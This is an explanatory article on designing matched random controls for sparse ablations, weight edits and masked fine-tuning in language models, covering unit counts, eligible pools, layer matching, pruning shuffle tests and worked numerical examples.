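# Matched random controls for sparse interventions in neural networks: size, layer distribution, update norm and seeds

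## Sparse interventions and the job of a random control

A matched random control helps researchers check whether a neural network's behaviour depends on the particular parts they have singled out. They find a small set of parts with some search method, switch those parts off or retrain them, and measure how much the behaviour changes. Then they do the same to a randomly chosen set. "Matched" means that the random set must share stated properties with the original one, such as its size or the layers it occupies, so that those properties cannot explain a difference between the two results. The method belongs to interpretability, the study of how trained networks produce their outputs, where finding parts and then intervening on them is now common enough that a survey, *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), presents it as a standard pipeline.

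### Layers, heads, neurons and weights

These networks are mostly transformers, the design behind today's large language models. A transformer turns each token of text (a word or a piece of one) into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer computes something from the vector and adds the result back to it. Researchers call this running total the residual stream.

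Each layer contains an attention block and a multilayer perceptron (MLP). The attention block moves information between tokens. It consists of several attention heads that work in parallel, and each head computes a weighting over the earlier tokens and carries a mix of their information forward. GPT-2 small, a much-studied model, has 12 layers with 12 heads each, 144 in all. The MLP works on one token at a time. It expands the token's vector into a longer list of intermediate values, applies a nonlinear function and projects the result back down. Each intermediate value is usually called a neuron, but *Let's Focus on Neuron* (Xu, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) uses the word for any single row of an MLP weight matrix, so "3% of neurons" can mean different things in different papers.

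Weights are the numbers, arranged in matrices, that are set during training and stay fixed while the model runs. Activations are the values that heads and neurons compute for each input.

### Three ways to intervene

A sparse intervention changes only a small subset of a model's units or weights. An ablation does this while the model runs, without changing the weights. The researcher replaces a unit's activation with zero, or with its average over some set of inputs, and sees what the model can no longer do. The outputs of a layer's attention heads pass through a shared matrix that mixes them, so they have to be overwritten before the mixing. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, found existing code that overwrote them after it. On GPT-2 small, the per-head effects from the wrong and right versions had a correlation of 0.057, and their lists of the five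 most important heads had no head in common.

A direct weight edit changes the stored weights in one computed step, without an ordinary training run. The simplest kind sets weights to zero, as *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) does with 1,000 selected weights. ROME, a more elaborate method tested in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023), overwrites a single fact by computing a small correction to one matrix in one MLP. In one example, the edited model places the Autonomous University of Madrid in Sweden.

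Masked fine-tuning is further training in which only the selected weights may change. At each step, the software computes a gradient, which gives the direction and relative size of the change in each weight that would reduce the error. It then multiplies the gradient by a mask that holds 1 for the selected weights and 0 for the others. In a first experiment, Xu and colleagues changed 6% of the parameters of Llama-2-7b-chat this way. The update norm, which is the distance between the starting and final weights, depends on the learning rate, the number of steps, the data and the choice of weights, so the researcher does not set it directly.

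### "A Few Bad Neurons"

O'Brien, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Bad Neurons*, used masked fine-tuning against sycophancy, the tendency of a chatbot to side with its user whatever the facts. Their models were Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. They started from a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that re-expresses a model's activations as a large number of features, few of them active at once. On those features they trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to tell sycophantic responses from others. They then translated the probe's weights back into positions in the vector that enters each MLP, kept the positions with the largest weights, and let only the model weights attached to those positions train. That came to 3.2% of what the paper calls neurons in the smaller model and 2.8% in the larger, spread over nine and eleven chosen layers. (These "neurons" are positions in the MLP's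 input and output vectors. They are not its intermediate units.)

Three of the benchmarks measure how often a model prefers the answer that agrees with the user's stated view. The smaller model's rate fell from 91.26% to 50.00% on questions about natural language processing and from 90.35% to 50.15% on philosophy, but rose from 50.22% to 79.60% on politics. The larger model followed the same pattern, and its rate on politics rose from 74.20% to 86.13%. The paper's discussion nevertheless lists politics among the improvements.

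The paper compares its method with the untrained model, fine-tuning on synthetic data, tuning of 48 attention heads, and a variant of the method that picks neurons with a probe on raw activations (the residual probe). It does not include a random subset anywhere in its text, tables or appendices.

The comparison with the untrained model does support a practical claim: training a few percent of these positions, on these data, moves the scores a long way. It cannot support the claim in the title, that particular neurons are the bad ones, because nobody knows what a random 3% of the same layers would have done after the same training. There is a specific reason to wonder. In a choice between two answers, a model that has merely become indifferent will also score about 50%. (The politics result counts against indifference as the whole story.)

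The other baselines do not show whether the selection matters. Head tuning differs from the main method in both the kind of unit and the training data. The residual-probe variant comes closest to a control because it changes the selection but keeps the layers and the data. In the smaller model, it reached 50.32% and 53.98%, compared with 50.00% and 50.15% for the main method. According to the paper, the top weights of the two probes differ strongly. If two quite different selections do about equally well, the selection may matter little, or both probes, each trained to detect sycophancy, may have found different parts of the same mechanism. A random subset would have helped distinguish between these explanations.

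*From Yes-Men to Truth-Tellers* (Chen et al., 2024), which introduced the head-tuning baseline, included a random control. It measured how often Llama-2-13B stood by a correct answer when the user objected. The untuned model did so 0.08% of the time. Training the 64 top-ranked heads raised this to 71.92%, and training 64 heads chosen at random from the whole model raised it to 60.11% on average over five repetitions, with a standard deviation of 7.37. The random heads therefore produced about 84% of the gain. Chen and colleagues took the result as support for their selection. It does support it, but selection added only about twelve points to the sixty gained by training random heads, a smaller benefit than the 71.92% alone would suggest.

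### What the gap contains

A localization claim is that the targeted set, the units selected by the search method, matters for a behaviour because of which units it contains. The usual evidence is that intervening on the targeted set changes the behaviour more than intervening on a random set, which is taken to show that the behaviour is located in the targeted set. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026) makes this inference. Zeroing 32 selected heads out of 576 left a sycophantic fraction of 0.4299, compared with 0.5925 after zeroing 32 random heads. The paper concludes that its ranking finds heads that carry the behaviour and not just heads that matter generically.

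That conclusion needs the two sets to differ only in which units they contain, and a plain random draw does not see to that. Write E(T) for the effect of the targeted set and E(R) for the effect of one random set with the same number of units. Let C be the average effect over all random sets of that size, B the average over those that also have the same number of units in each layer (the same layer profile), and A the average over those that in addition change the model by the same amount. Then

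E(T) − E(R) = [E(T) − A] + [A − B] + [B − C] + [C − E(R)]

The first bracket is the part due to the method's choice of units, and only this part can support a claim about particular units. The second comes from the size of the change, the third from which layers the units are in, and the fourth from random variation in a single draw. Adding the restrictions in a different order would give somewhat different middle terms, because layers also differ in the size of their weights and activations.

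Huang's study allows a partial version of this sum. The effect is the drop in the log-probability of the correct next word in a copying task, averaged over separate ablations of single heads. The five selected heads averaged 0.412 nats (the unit of natural logarithms), random heads from the whole model 0.029, and random heads from the same layers 0.051. Layers therefore account for 0.022 of the average gap of 0.383. The remaining 0.361 comes from the choice of heads and any difference in how strongly each ablation disturbs the model, which Huang did not match. Chance variation between random draws matters a little more than layers. 90% of the draws fell between −0.033 and 0.113, so a researcher with a single draw could easily have reported a gap of 0.30 or 0.44, though either would still support the claim.

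Hase and colleagues found that, for ROME edits in the language model GPT-J, the choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in edit success, while a standard localization score explained 1.6%. Much of the layer effect may come from the last layer they tried, since edits succeeded almost fully at all the others. Even so, a control that happened to use that layer would have made edits at nearly any other location look unusually effective.

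The size of the change is the easiest part to overlook. Zeroing a large weight disturbs the model more than zeroing a tiny one, and two masked fine-tuning runs with identical settings can move their weights by different distances. A search method that tends to pick large weights, or weights that train quickly, will beat a random set partly because its changes are larger.

A single random control can give an unrepresentative result by chance. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) reports a control ablation in the model Pythia 1B that gave 36.05% on the paper's measure with the first random seed, but averaged 8.02% over eight further seeds. In *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?*, Kadir and Sonntag (2026) redirected the attention of random sets of heads in a vision-language model and scored the effect on a scale from −1 to 1. Single draws, each with the same layer profile as a selected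 set, scored from −0.34 to +0.84. Two earlier papers on such heads had each relied on one draw. Researchers can account for this variation by drawing many random sets and comparing the targeted set's result with the null distribution they form. In fine-tuning, the same random subset can also give different results on different runs, because the training seed changes the order of the data.

### Each matching rule poses its own question

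Huang compared the same five heads with 1,000 random draws from the whole model and 1,000 from the same layers, and kept the two results separate. The first comparison tests whether the heads matter more than any five heads, and the second tests whether they matter more than other heads in their own layers. The heads passed both tests, but a set could pass only the first, in which case the finding would be about the layers rather than the specific heads. *Thought Anchors* (2025) gives this as its reason for drawing control heads layer by layer, so that the choice of layers cannot explain a difference.

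Stricter rules for choosing the control narrow the comparison further. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* draws its 1,000 control weights from the same matrices and the same tenths of the magnitude range as the targeted weights, so the two sets are similar in size and location. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026), which ablates sparse autoencoder features, adds random features to the control until it removes about as much from the residual stream as the targeted ablation did, so the number of features can differ. The comparison also depends on the eligible pool, meaning all the units from which a control may be drawn. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) matches the layer profile of its targets but first removes the 50,000 top-ranked neurons from the pool, so it compares the targets with neurons it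 had already ranked as less relevant.

The right matching rule depends on the claim. A layer-matched control cannot test whether a behaviour depends on the middle layers, because it has the same layer distribution as the intervention. For a claim about particular neurons, an unrestricted random draw is too weak a control.

### Which way a mismatch pushes the result

A poorly matched random control can err in either direction, so a reader can't correct for it. In fine-tuning, a random set makes the targeted set look better than it is when many of the random units are in layers where training achieves little. *DiaBlo* (2025), a paper on efficient fine-tuning, trained one block of eight layers at a time in Llama3-8B and tested the model on school mathematics problems. Accuracy was 60.67% after training layers 0–7, 58.92% for layers 8–15, 40.47% for layers 16–23 and 31.63% for layers 24–31. On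 these figures, a targeted set in the first block would beat a control in the last by 29 points even if all the units within a layer were interchangeable. *Flexible Realignment of Language Models* (2025) found the same tendency when training on human preferences, with substantial gains from the bottom layers and limited gains from the top.

In ablation the problem is often the reverse, because a random set can include a fragile component that the targeted set never touches. Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures*, removed whole layers from Qwen3.5-0.8B, which has 6 layers of ordinary attention and 18 of a substitute that needs less computation. They measured perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting text. Removing the 6 attention layers raised it from 7.6 to 625. Removing 6 random layers raised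 it to 41,154 on average over five draws, which makes the attention layers look about 66 times less important than layers in general. But nearly all of that average came from one draw, which included layer 0 and gave 204,370. The other four draws averaged 350, less than the 625 for the attention layers, so compared with those four the attention layers look more important than random ones. Layer 0 is not an attention layer, so the targeted set could not include it, but a random draw of 6 layers from 24 includes it one time in four. A researcher with a single draw would therefore have had roughly a one-in-four chance of reporting that the attention layers matter less than random ones.

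Each error can also occur in reverse. A fine-tuning control can land in layers that train unusually well, and an ablation control can land in layers that hardly matter. The direction of the bias depends on how sensitive the targeted and control layers are, which is hard to establish for *A Few Bad Neurons*. Its appendix describes a search for the best layers among the last 30% of the model, yet the final list for the smaller model begins with layers 5, 6, 7 and 8. If Gemma-2 trains at all like Llama3-8B, a random subset from the whole model would have been too easy to beat if the targeted neurons were mostly in early layers, and too hard to beat if they were mostly in late ones.

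## Choosing the pool and matching the number of units

Before drawing a random control, a researcher has to decide how many units it will contain and which units are eligible. A unit can be anything from a single weight to a whole attention head, and two sets with the same number of units can cover very different amounts of the model.

### What counts as one unit

The smallest unit is a single weight. A value vector is the output weights of one neuron, which the MLP scales by the neuron's activation and adds to the residual stream. A whole neuron also includes its input weights. An attention head is much larger. In GPT-2 small, where the residual stream has 768 entries, a neuron has 768 input weights and 768 output weights. A head has 196,608 weights (excluding biases), the same number as 128 neurons.

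Many recent models use a gated MLP, which has a third matrix. The formula in *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* makes the activation of neuron j, for an input vector x,

a_j = σ(g_j · x) × (u_j · x)

Here g_j is the neuron's row in the gate matrix, u_j is its row in the up matrix, and σ is a nonlinear function. The MLP then adds a_j w_j to the residual stream, where w_j is the neuron's value vector in the down matrix. So each neuron has one vector of weights in each of three matrices. In QwQ-32B, each vector has 5,120 entries, so a neuron has 3 × 5,120 = 15,360 weights.

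| Unit in one MLP of QwQ-32B | Weights per unit | Weights in 1,000 units |
|---|---|---|
| Scalar weight | 1 | 1,000 |
| Value vector | 5,120 | 5.12 million |
| Whole neuron | 15,360 | 15.36 million |
| Position in the MLP's input and output vectors | 82,944 | 82.94 million |

The last row describes the kind of unit that O'Brien and colleagues call a neuron. It is so large because every position connects to all 27,648 intermediate neurons in each of the three matrices.

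The number of neurons is a sensible measure of an ablation's size, since zeroing a neuron's activation cancels everything the neuron would have contributed. It is a poor measure for masked fine-tuning because the mask applies to weights, and training 1,000 whole neurons can adjust three times as many weights as training 1,000 value vectors.

The targeted and random sets can contain different numbers of parameters even when both have the same number of units and use one definition of a unit, such as the matrix row that Xu and colleagues call a neuron. Software usually stores the down matrix with one row per output position, so in QwQ-32B its rows have 27,648 entries, while rows of the gate and up matrices have 5,120. Suppose a search method picks 1,000 rows, all from the gate matrix. They contain 5.12 million weights. A random draw of 1,000 rows from the whole MLP includes some of the longer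 down-matrix rows and contains about 7.03 million weights on average, 37% more. The counts match if the random draw takes the same number of rows from each matrix as the search method did.

### The eligible pool

The pool should contain every unit that the search method could have selected and no others. A useful check is to consider a method that picks units at random from its search space. Because it uses no information about the units, it should on average have the same effect as its random control.

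It won't tie if the pool is wider than the search space. Suppose the method searched a quarter of the units in the pool, those units have an average effect e, and the rest have no effect at all. A control drawn from the whole pool then averages e/4 per unit, and the blind method appears to have found units four times as important as random ones. (Where the extra units are more fragile than the searched ones, as with layer 0 in the experiment by Borobia and colleagues, the error runs the other way.)

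If the method ranked only MLP neurons, the pool should exclude attention heads and embeddings. *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment* (2026) selects its "core" parameters proportionally across layers and components, to avoid concentrating the damage in one layer. A random control for such a set should keep the same proportions.

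When researchers choose layers through a separate search, as O'Brien and colleagues did, they can reasonably draw random controls from either of two pools, depending on the claim they want to support. Controls drawn only from the chosen layers test the choice of neurons, while controls drawn from all the layers the search considered test the whole procedure, including the choice of layers.

Zeroing a neuron has no effect if its activation is already zero on every test input, and a method that compares activations would never have ranked such a neuron highly. If 30% of the pool is silent in this way, zeroing a random control of 1,000 neurons changes the activations of only about 700. Researchers can avoid this by removing silent units from the pool before drawing the control, using a threshold fixed in advance and the data on which the search method ran.

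*On Emergent Social World Models* (2026) does nearly the opposite. In 20 models, it ablates a "theory of mind" network, the units that a test contrast picks out for reasoning about other people's beliefs, and compares the result with ablating a "least active" network. It predicts, among other things, that the first ablation will do more harm on theory-of-mind tasks. This prediction is easy to meet because the least active units are about the weakest control available. Ablating many sets of ordinary, active units might also do more harm than ablating the least active ones.

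### Overlap with the targeted set

A control drawn at random from the whole pool will often contain some of the targeted units. If each set has K units and the pool has N, each control unit has a K/N chance of being a target, so the two sets share K²/N units on average. For two sets of 1,000 from a pool of 10,000, the average is 100 shared units with a standard deviation of about 9, so nearly all draws share between 80 and 120.

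Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues used this expected overlap to check their search method in *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025). For each of 67 grammatical phenomena, they searched two halves of the data separately for the 1% of units that respond most differently to grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. The two sets shared between 63% and 95% of their units, depending on the phenomenon. The overlap expected by chance is 1% (reported in the paper as 0.01% of all units in the model). When they used only grammatical sentences and randomly labelled half of them "ungrammatical", the overlap fell to 1.03%, almost exactly chance. The method therefore finds units that respond repeatably, but this does not prove that the behaviour depends on them.

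When the pool is large, two circuits can overlap more than chance predicts and still share few connections. Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, compared circuits, small subgraphs of a model that can perform a task nearly as well as the whole model. For a typical pair of tasks, the circuits shared 11% of the connections found in at least one of them. For two random circuits that each contain 1% of a model's connections, that figure would be about 0.5%. Nearly all the overlaps were therefore significantly above chance, but Hanna and colleagues describe them as low and note that significance depends on how one models a random circuit.

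A random set that overlaps the targeted set carries part of its effect. If effects are additive, excluding the K targeted units from the pool of N before drawing widens the average gap between the targeted and random effects by a factor of 1/(1 − K/N). The gap grows by 1% when the targeted set is 1% of the pool, by 11% when it is 10% and by 33% when it is 25%. Exclusion therefore hardly matters for most neuron studies, but it matters a lot for whole layers. For example, 6 layers drawn at random from 24 include an average of 1.5 layers from any given set of 6.

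### Excluding the high scorers as well

Some researchers go further and exclude every high-scoring unit, selected or not. An invented pool of 10,000 units shows what this exclusion can do. Each of the 1,000 targeted units has an effect of 1, each of the next 1,000 in the ranking has an effect of 0.8, and each of the remaining 8,000 has an effect of 0.1. The effects add up, so the targeted set scores 1,000.

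| Rule for drawing 1,000 control units | Average control effect | Targeted effect as a multiple |
|---|---|---|
| Any unit in the pool | 260 | 3.8 |
| Any unit except the targeted ones | 178 | 5.6 |
| Any unit outside the top 2,000 | 100 | 10 |
| Only the next 1,000 in the ranking | 800 | 1.25 |

The targeted set is the same in every row. Under the third rule, it appears ten times as important as a random set, even though the 1,000 units ranked just below it have 80% as large an effect.

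A researcher may want to exclude high-scoring units from the control pool because, even outside the targeted set, they are probably involved in the behaviour under study. This would do no harm if the ranking were pure noise. But if the score tracks something other than the behaviour, such as how active a unit is in general, exclusion removes generally active units from the control and leaves them in the targeted set. The null distribution is then too weak, and ordinary activity can be mistaken for a special role in the behaviour.

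*Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* excludes the 50,000 top-ranked neurons from its random draws, whether the targeted set has 1,000 neurons or 30,000. These are 2.8% of the model's 1,769,472 neurons. For a targeted set of 5,000, an equal-sized draw from the whole model would contain about 141 of them, including about 14 targets. If importance is spread thinly over the model, excluding those 141 makes little difference. If it is concentrated in the top 50,000, the draw from the whole model would contain about 141 important neurons and the restricted draw none. In either case, the control cannot show whether the neurons ranked 5,001 to 50,000 would have worked as well as the top 5,000.

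Drawing control units at random from the whole of a properly chosen pool is the better default. Excluding the targeted units is harmless when they are a small share of the pool and the researcher reports the exclusion. A researcher who excludes all high-scoring units also needs a second control, drawn from the units just below the cut-off.

### Sweeping the size

A comparison at one size can mislead, because the difference between targeted and random sets shrinks as K grows. At K = N the two sets are identical. The gap usually starts to close well before that, partly because the targeted ablation can't do much more damage once performance has fallen to chance. A larger random set is also more likely to include a unit the model depends on. If ablating any one of 50 units is enough to cripple a model, a random 0.125% of all units includes at least one of them about 6% of the time, and a random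 1% about 40% of the time. In fine-tuning, a random set can perform nearly as well as the targeted one at a modest size, as Chen and colleagues found with 64 random heads.

AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025), in *The LLM Language Network*, ran a sweep of this kind, using a procedure from neuroscience for finding the brain's language areas. They gave each model 240 sentences and 240 strings of non-words and recorded the activation of every unit in each layer's output. They then ranked the units by how much more strongly they responded to sentences than to non-words, using a t-statistic (the difference in means divided by its standard error). In ten models, they ablated the top 0.125% to 1% of units and compared the results with those from ablating equal numbers of random units, averaged over three draws. The scores below are averages over three language benchmarks.

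| Model and intact score | Ablated units | 0.125% | 0.25% | 0.5% | 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B, 69.70 | Language | 45.43 | 43.64 | 38.64 | 38.21 |
| | Random | 69.54 | 69.60 | 68.90 | 60.25 |
| LLaMA-2-13B, 75.76 | Language | 69.33 | 59.81 | 34.75 | 36.86 |
| | Random | 75.33 | 73.99 | 74.45 | 72.90 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct, 77.05 | Language | 75.43 | 72.20 | 68.83 | 55.88 |
| | Random | 76.93 | 76.86 | 76.85 | 76.09 |

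In LLaMA-2-13B, the gap between the damage from language units and from random units is 6 points at the smallest size and about 40 at 0.5%, so a paper that reported only one size could have described the effect as modest or enormous. In Gemma-2B, the gap narrows between 0.5% and 1%, because the damage from random units rises from 0.8 points to 9.5 while the language units do almost no further harm. On one benchmark, which requires choosing between two sentences, the model's score had already fallen to about 52% at 0.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The paper's summary that ablating random units is almost the same as ablating none does not fit Gemma-2B at 1%.

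A sweep also allows comparisons across sizes, which here favour the localization claim. In nine of the ten models, the smallest set of language units did more damage than a random set eight times as large, so the number of units cannot explain the difference. The exception is GPT2-XL, where the two were nearly equal (68.88 and 68.76).

### Layers and outliers in the language-network study

Layer distribution might explain part of the gap between the language units and the random units. AlKhamissi and colleagues note in their appendix that the language units cluster in particular layers. They sampled an equal number of random units from all the remaining units in the model, and they describe no matching by layer. The documentation in a public copy of their code lists an option to draw units from a chosen range of the ranking, such as the 80th to 90th percentile, but none to fix the number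 per layer. Excluding the targeted units from the pool matters less, since it widens the gap by about 1% at most.

Two sets with the same number of units can also differ in how many distinct positions they touch. In the residual stream, zeroing a position after layer 10 removes everything the model has added there so far, and zeroing it again after layer 11 removes only what layer 11 added. In LLaMA-3.1-8B, a random draw of 1% of the units (1,310) touches about 1,130 of the 4,096 positions. A search method that favours the same positions in layer after layer could touch far fewer, and its set would then be a different kind of intervention despite the equal count.

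Hanna and colleagues also object that the damage could come from zeroing outlier units, with no language network involved. Some units have activations up to 20 times larger than others in the same layer, and merely storing these units less precisely can ruin a model. They argue that a method based on differences in activation is prone to select such units. The t-statistic divides by the spread of the activations, so size alone does not raise a unit's rank, which weakens their claim about selection. Outliers could still explain the damage, because AlKhamissi and colleagues did not match the two sets on activation size.

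In related experiments, selected units sometimes had a larger effect than an equal number of random units and sometimes did not. *On the Analogy between Human Brain and LLMs* (2025) disabled 5,228 MLP neurons (of 458,752) that it had linked to grammar, which changed the grammatical category of the predicted next word 41.2% of the time. Disabling the same number of random neurons in each layer changed it only 3.6% of the time, so the distribution across layers does not explain the gap in that model. Kryvosheieva and colleagues found that ablating their top 1% of units reduced accuracy by an average of 7.61%, ranging from 20.91% in Gemma-3-4B to 0.76% in DeepSeek-LLM-7B. Ablating a random 1% reduced it by an average of 1.68%, and the targeted units also did more damage than random ones at 0.5% and 5%. *Lesioned Multimodal Language Models Reproduce Aphasic Picture-Naming Patterns* (2026) perturbed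 models to imitate the naming errors of people with aphasia, and random subsets matched the patients' overall error patterns as well as equally large sets of selected units did.

AlKhamissi and colleagues got mixed results when they used the same approach to look for units specialized in reasoning about beliefs rather than in language. In Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, ablating the top 1% of units lowered the score on a belief-tracking test from 70.60 to 66.81, while ablating a random 1% lowered it to 53.48.

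## Matching the layer distribution

A random control can match an intervention's number of units but place most of them in different layers. This problem arose in research on pruning, the removal of weights to make a network smaller. Pruning papers usually compared a new method with removing the same number of weights at random from the whole network, and the new method usually did better. In 2020, two groups independently compared several methods with random removal that took the same share of weights from each layer as the method did, and the advantage largely disappeared.

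### Layerwise shuffling in pruning research

A pruning method scores every weight and removes the lowest-scoring ones. It outputs a mask like the one in masked fine-tuning, with a 1 for each weight it keeps and a 0 for each it removes. The remaining weights then train as usual.

In *Pruning Neural Networks at Initialization*, Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020) studied four methods that choose the mask before training. Magnitude pruning keeps the largest weights, SNIP keeps those whose removal would change the error most, GraSP tries to preserve the strength of the gradients, and SynFlow favours weights on the strongest paths through the network. The team tested these methods with layerwise shuffling, randomly rearranging the ones and zeros within each layer's mask before training the network. A shuffled mask removes the same fraction of each layer as the original but picks the weights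 by chance, so it is a layer-matched random control.

Accuracy after shuffling stayed the same or rose in every case tested, across four image classifiers. This suggests that a lot of the benefit comes from how many weights are removed from each layer, rather than which ones. On ResNet-18, SNIP could remove 89.3% of the weights before accuracy fell, while uniform random removal managed only 20%. But a random pick did about as well as SNIP once it used SNIP's per-layer proportions, so the gap between those two figures does not show that SNIP is good at picking individual weights.

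Magnitude pruning removes the smallest weights. Standard initialization gives each layer's weights a different spread, so magnitude pruning removes more from some layers than from others. When Frankle and colleagues gave every layer the same spread, it removed the same fraction from each layer and did no better than uniform random removal.

*Sanity-Checking Pruning Methods* (Su, Chen and colleagues, 2020) ran the same test, called "layerwise rearrange", on SNIP, GraSP and the lottery-ticket method. The lottery-ticket method trains the full network, keeps the positions of the largest trained weights and resets those weights to their starting values. None of the three methods lost accuracy. Masks computed from scrambled images with random labels also did as well as the originals, so the methods had used very little information from their data.

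Su and colleagues then built masks without any search. They had noticed that good masks from the three methods keep a larger share of the early layers. For a ResNet with L layers, they kept a share of layer l proportional to (L − l + 1)² + (L − l + 1), except that they always kept 30% of the final layer. They chose the weights within each layer at random. The table gives test accuracy in percent.

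| Network, images and share removed | Lottery ticket | SNIP | GraSP | Random with set layer shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet32, CIFAR-10, 95% | 91.37 | 91.20 | 91.80 | 91.60 |
| ResNet32, CIFAR-10, 98% | 88.92 | 87.94 | 89.21 | 89.10 |
| VGG19, CIFAR-10, 98% | 10.00 | 81.37 | 91.90 | 92.45 |
| ResNet32, Tiny-ImageNet, 98% | not given | 32.09 | 39.43 | 43.93 |
| VGG19, Tiny-ImageNet, 98% | not given | 9.37 | 57.08 | 55.87 |

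The random masks are level with the best method or ahead of it in most rows and a little behind GraSP in the last. (CIFAR-10 has ten classes, so 10.00 is chance. Su and colleagues explain such collapses by layers that a method has left with hardly any weights.)

### Where the choice of weights did matter

Magnitude pruning after training is an exception to this result. When Frankle and colleagues pruned a trained network this way and retrained it from its learned weights, shuffling the mask lowered accuracy. SNIP, SynFlow and magnitude pruning also became more accurate, and more sensitive to shuffling, as they were applied later in training.

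Su and colleagues found something similar for learning rate rewinding, which also prunes a trained network and retrains it from its learned weights. ResNet32 reached 93.02% accuracy with 95% of its weights pruned. When they permuted the values of the surviving weights within each layer, without changing the mask, accuracy fell to 91.29%, about the same as with the lottery-ticket method. They inferred that rearranging the mask, a harsher test, would also lower accuracy, but did not report running it.

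The lottery-ticket masks also come from a trained network, yet Su and colleagues could rearrange them freely once the weights were reset to their initial values. The choice of weights therefore seems to matter when the weights keep their trained values. Ablations and fine-tuning runs on a language model are closer to this case than to pruning an untrained network. The pruning results show that a layer profile can account for a method's whole advantage, but they are no reason to assume it does so in a trained language model.

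*Why is Pruning at Initialization Immune to Reinitializing and Shuffling?* (Singh and Liu, 2021) offers a partial explanation. Singh and Liu measured how far each treatment shifts the distribution of remaining weights, using the Wasserstein distance, which is roughly the least total movement needed to turn one distribution into another. The average shift across layers was 0.008 to 0.016 for shuffling, depending on the method and network, and 0.041 to 0.065 for uniform random pruning. Before training, all the weights in a layer are drawn from a single distribution, so it is unsurprising that one random subset can replace another.

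A more recent method does beat layerwise shuffling. Arora and Teuscher (2025), in *Winning the Lottery by Preserving Network Training Dynamics with Concrete Ticket Search*, argue that SNIP and its relatives fail because they score each weight as if it were the only one removed. Their method freezes the weights, jointly learns a probability of keeping each one, and then keeps the weights with the highest probabilities. The main version trains these probabilities to keep the sparse network's outputs close to the full network's.

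With 1.44% of ResNet-20's weights left, this version reached 80.26% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 70.18% for SynFlow, the best of the three older methods Arora and Teuscher tested at that sparsity. The comparison is slightly uneven because the new method prunes after 7.5 epochs (passes through the data) of training, while SynFlow prunes before any. But a variant of the new method that prunes before training also did better than its own shuffled masks on both ResNet-20 and the larger VGG-16, especially when few weights remained. So the failures of 2020 were due to the particular scoring methods, and selecting individual weights can do better than shuffling them within each layer, even in an untrained network.

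### Drawing a layer-matched control

The same idea applies to neurons and heads. For each layer, let N be the number of eligible units and k the number the search method selected.

1. Take the k targeted units out of the layer's pool.
2. Draw k of the remaining N − k units at random, without replacement.
3. Do this for every layer that contains targets, and combine the draws into one control set.
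4. Apply the intervention to that set exactly as to the targeted set, then repeat from step 2 with a new subset seed.

Suppose the targeted set in GPT-2 small contains two heads in layer 1, one in layer 6 and three in layer 8. Each layer has 12 heads, so there are 45 ways to choose the same number of untargeted heads in layer 1, 11 ways in layer 6 and 84 ways in layer 8, which makes 41,580 possible controls. This is plenty for a null distribution, but the number shrinks quickly when the targets are concentrated in one layer.

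Matching by layer alone is often too coarse. If the targeted set mixes heads and neurons, the control needs to match the number of heads and the number of neurons in each layer. If it consists of weights or matrix rows, the counts should match in each matrix, since the matrices of an MLP have different functions. A few architectures need a finer match, such as the mixture-of-experts model OLMoE, where a router sends each token to 8 of the 64 small MLPs, or experts, in a layer. Intervening on a neuron in an expert that the router seldom picks will have little effect in any test, so a neuron-level control should also match the expert, or at least how often the router uses it.

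When the targeted set consists of individual weights, they can be concentrated in a few neurons. Suppose 10,000 targeted weights all belong to 20 neurons in one MLP of GPT-2 small. A random draw of 10,000 weights from the same input matrix would touch nearly all of the layer's 3,072 neurons, with about three weights from each on average. Ablating the targeted set would severely disrupt 20 neurons, and the control would not reproduce that effect even though its layer counts match.

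Frankle and colleagues found this with SynFlow. At high sparsity, it removed 31% of ResNet-20's neurons entirely, but only 1% when they shuffled its masks. At the most extreme sparsities, the shuffled masks were more accurate than the originals in two of the networks, which they connect to the difference in removed neurons. If a method takes weights from 20 neurons in a matrix, a researcher can preserve that concentration by drawing 20 random neurons from the same matrix and taking as many weights from each as the method took from its counterpart.

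Splitting the pool more finely makes the control more like the target, but it leaves fewer units to draw from. The algorithm breaks down when a layer has fewer units left than it has targets. If a method selects 7 of a layer's 12 heads, only 5 remain. There are several ways around this:

- **Allow overlap.** Draw 7 heads from all 12, including the targets. About 4 of the 7 will be targets on average. If effects add up, the gap for that layer shrinks to 5/12 of what a control without overlap would show, so a small gap there is weak evidence against the selection. The researcher should use the same rule in every layer and report the overlap.
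- **Shrink both sets.** Compare random groups of 3 targeted heads with random groups of 3 others. This avoids overlap, but it tests parts of the targeted set and can miss an effect that needs all 7 heads together.
- **Borrow from a neighbouring layer.** This keeps the size and gives up part of the layer match, so it is the least attractive of the three.

If the method selected every unit in a layer, no units are left in that layer to use as a control, so the experiment can support a claim about the layer but not about its individual units.

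### How much of the gap belongs to the layers

Here is an invented example. A model has 24 layers of equal size, and a search method selects 100 neurons, 20 in each of 5 layers. A uniform random draw of 100 neurons puts about 79 of them in the other 19 layers. The researcher ablates the targeted set and many random sets of both kinds, and finds these average falls in accuracy:

| Ablated neurons | Fall in accuracy |
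|---|---|
| Targeted set | 11 points |
| Random, same number in each layer | 9 points |
| Random, from the whole model | 2 points |

The targeted set has more than five times the measured effect of the uniform control, a gap of 9 points. Layer distribution accounts for 7 of those points, which are the difference between the uniform and layer-matched random controls. Only the remaining 2 points can come from the method's choice of neurons within layers, and some of that may reflect how active the chosen neurons are.

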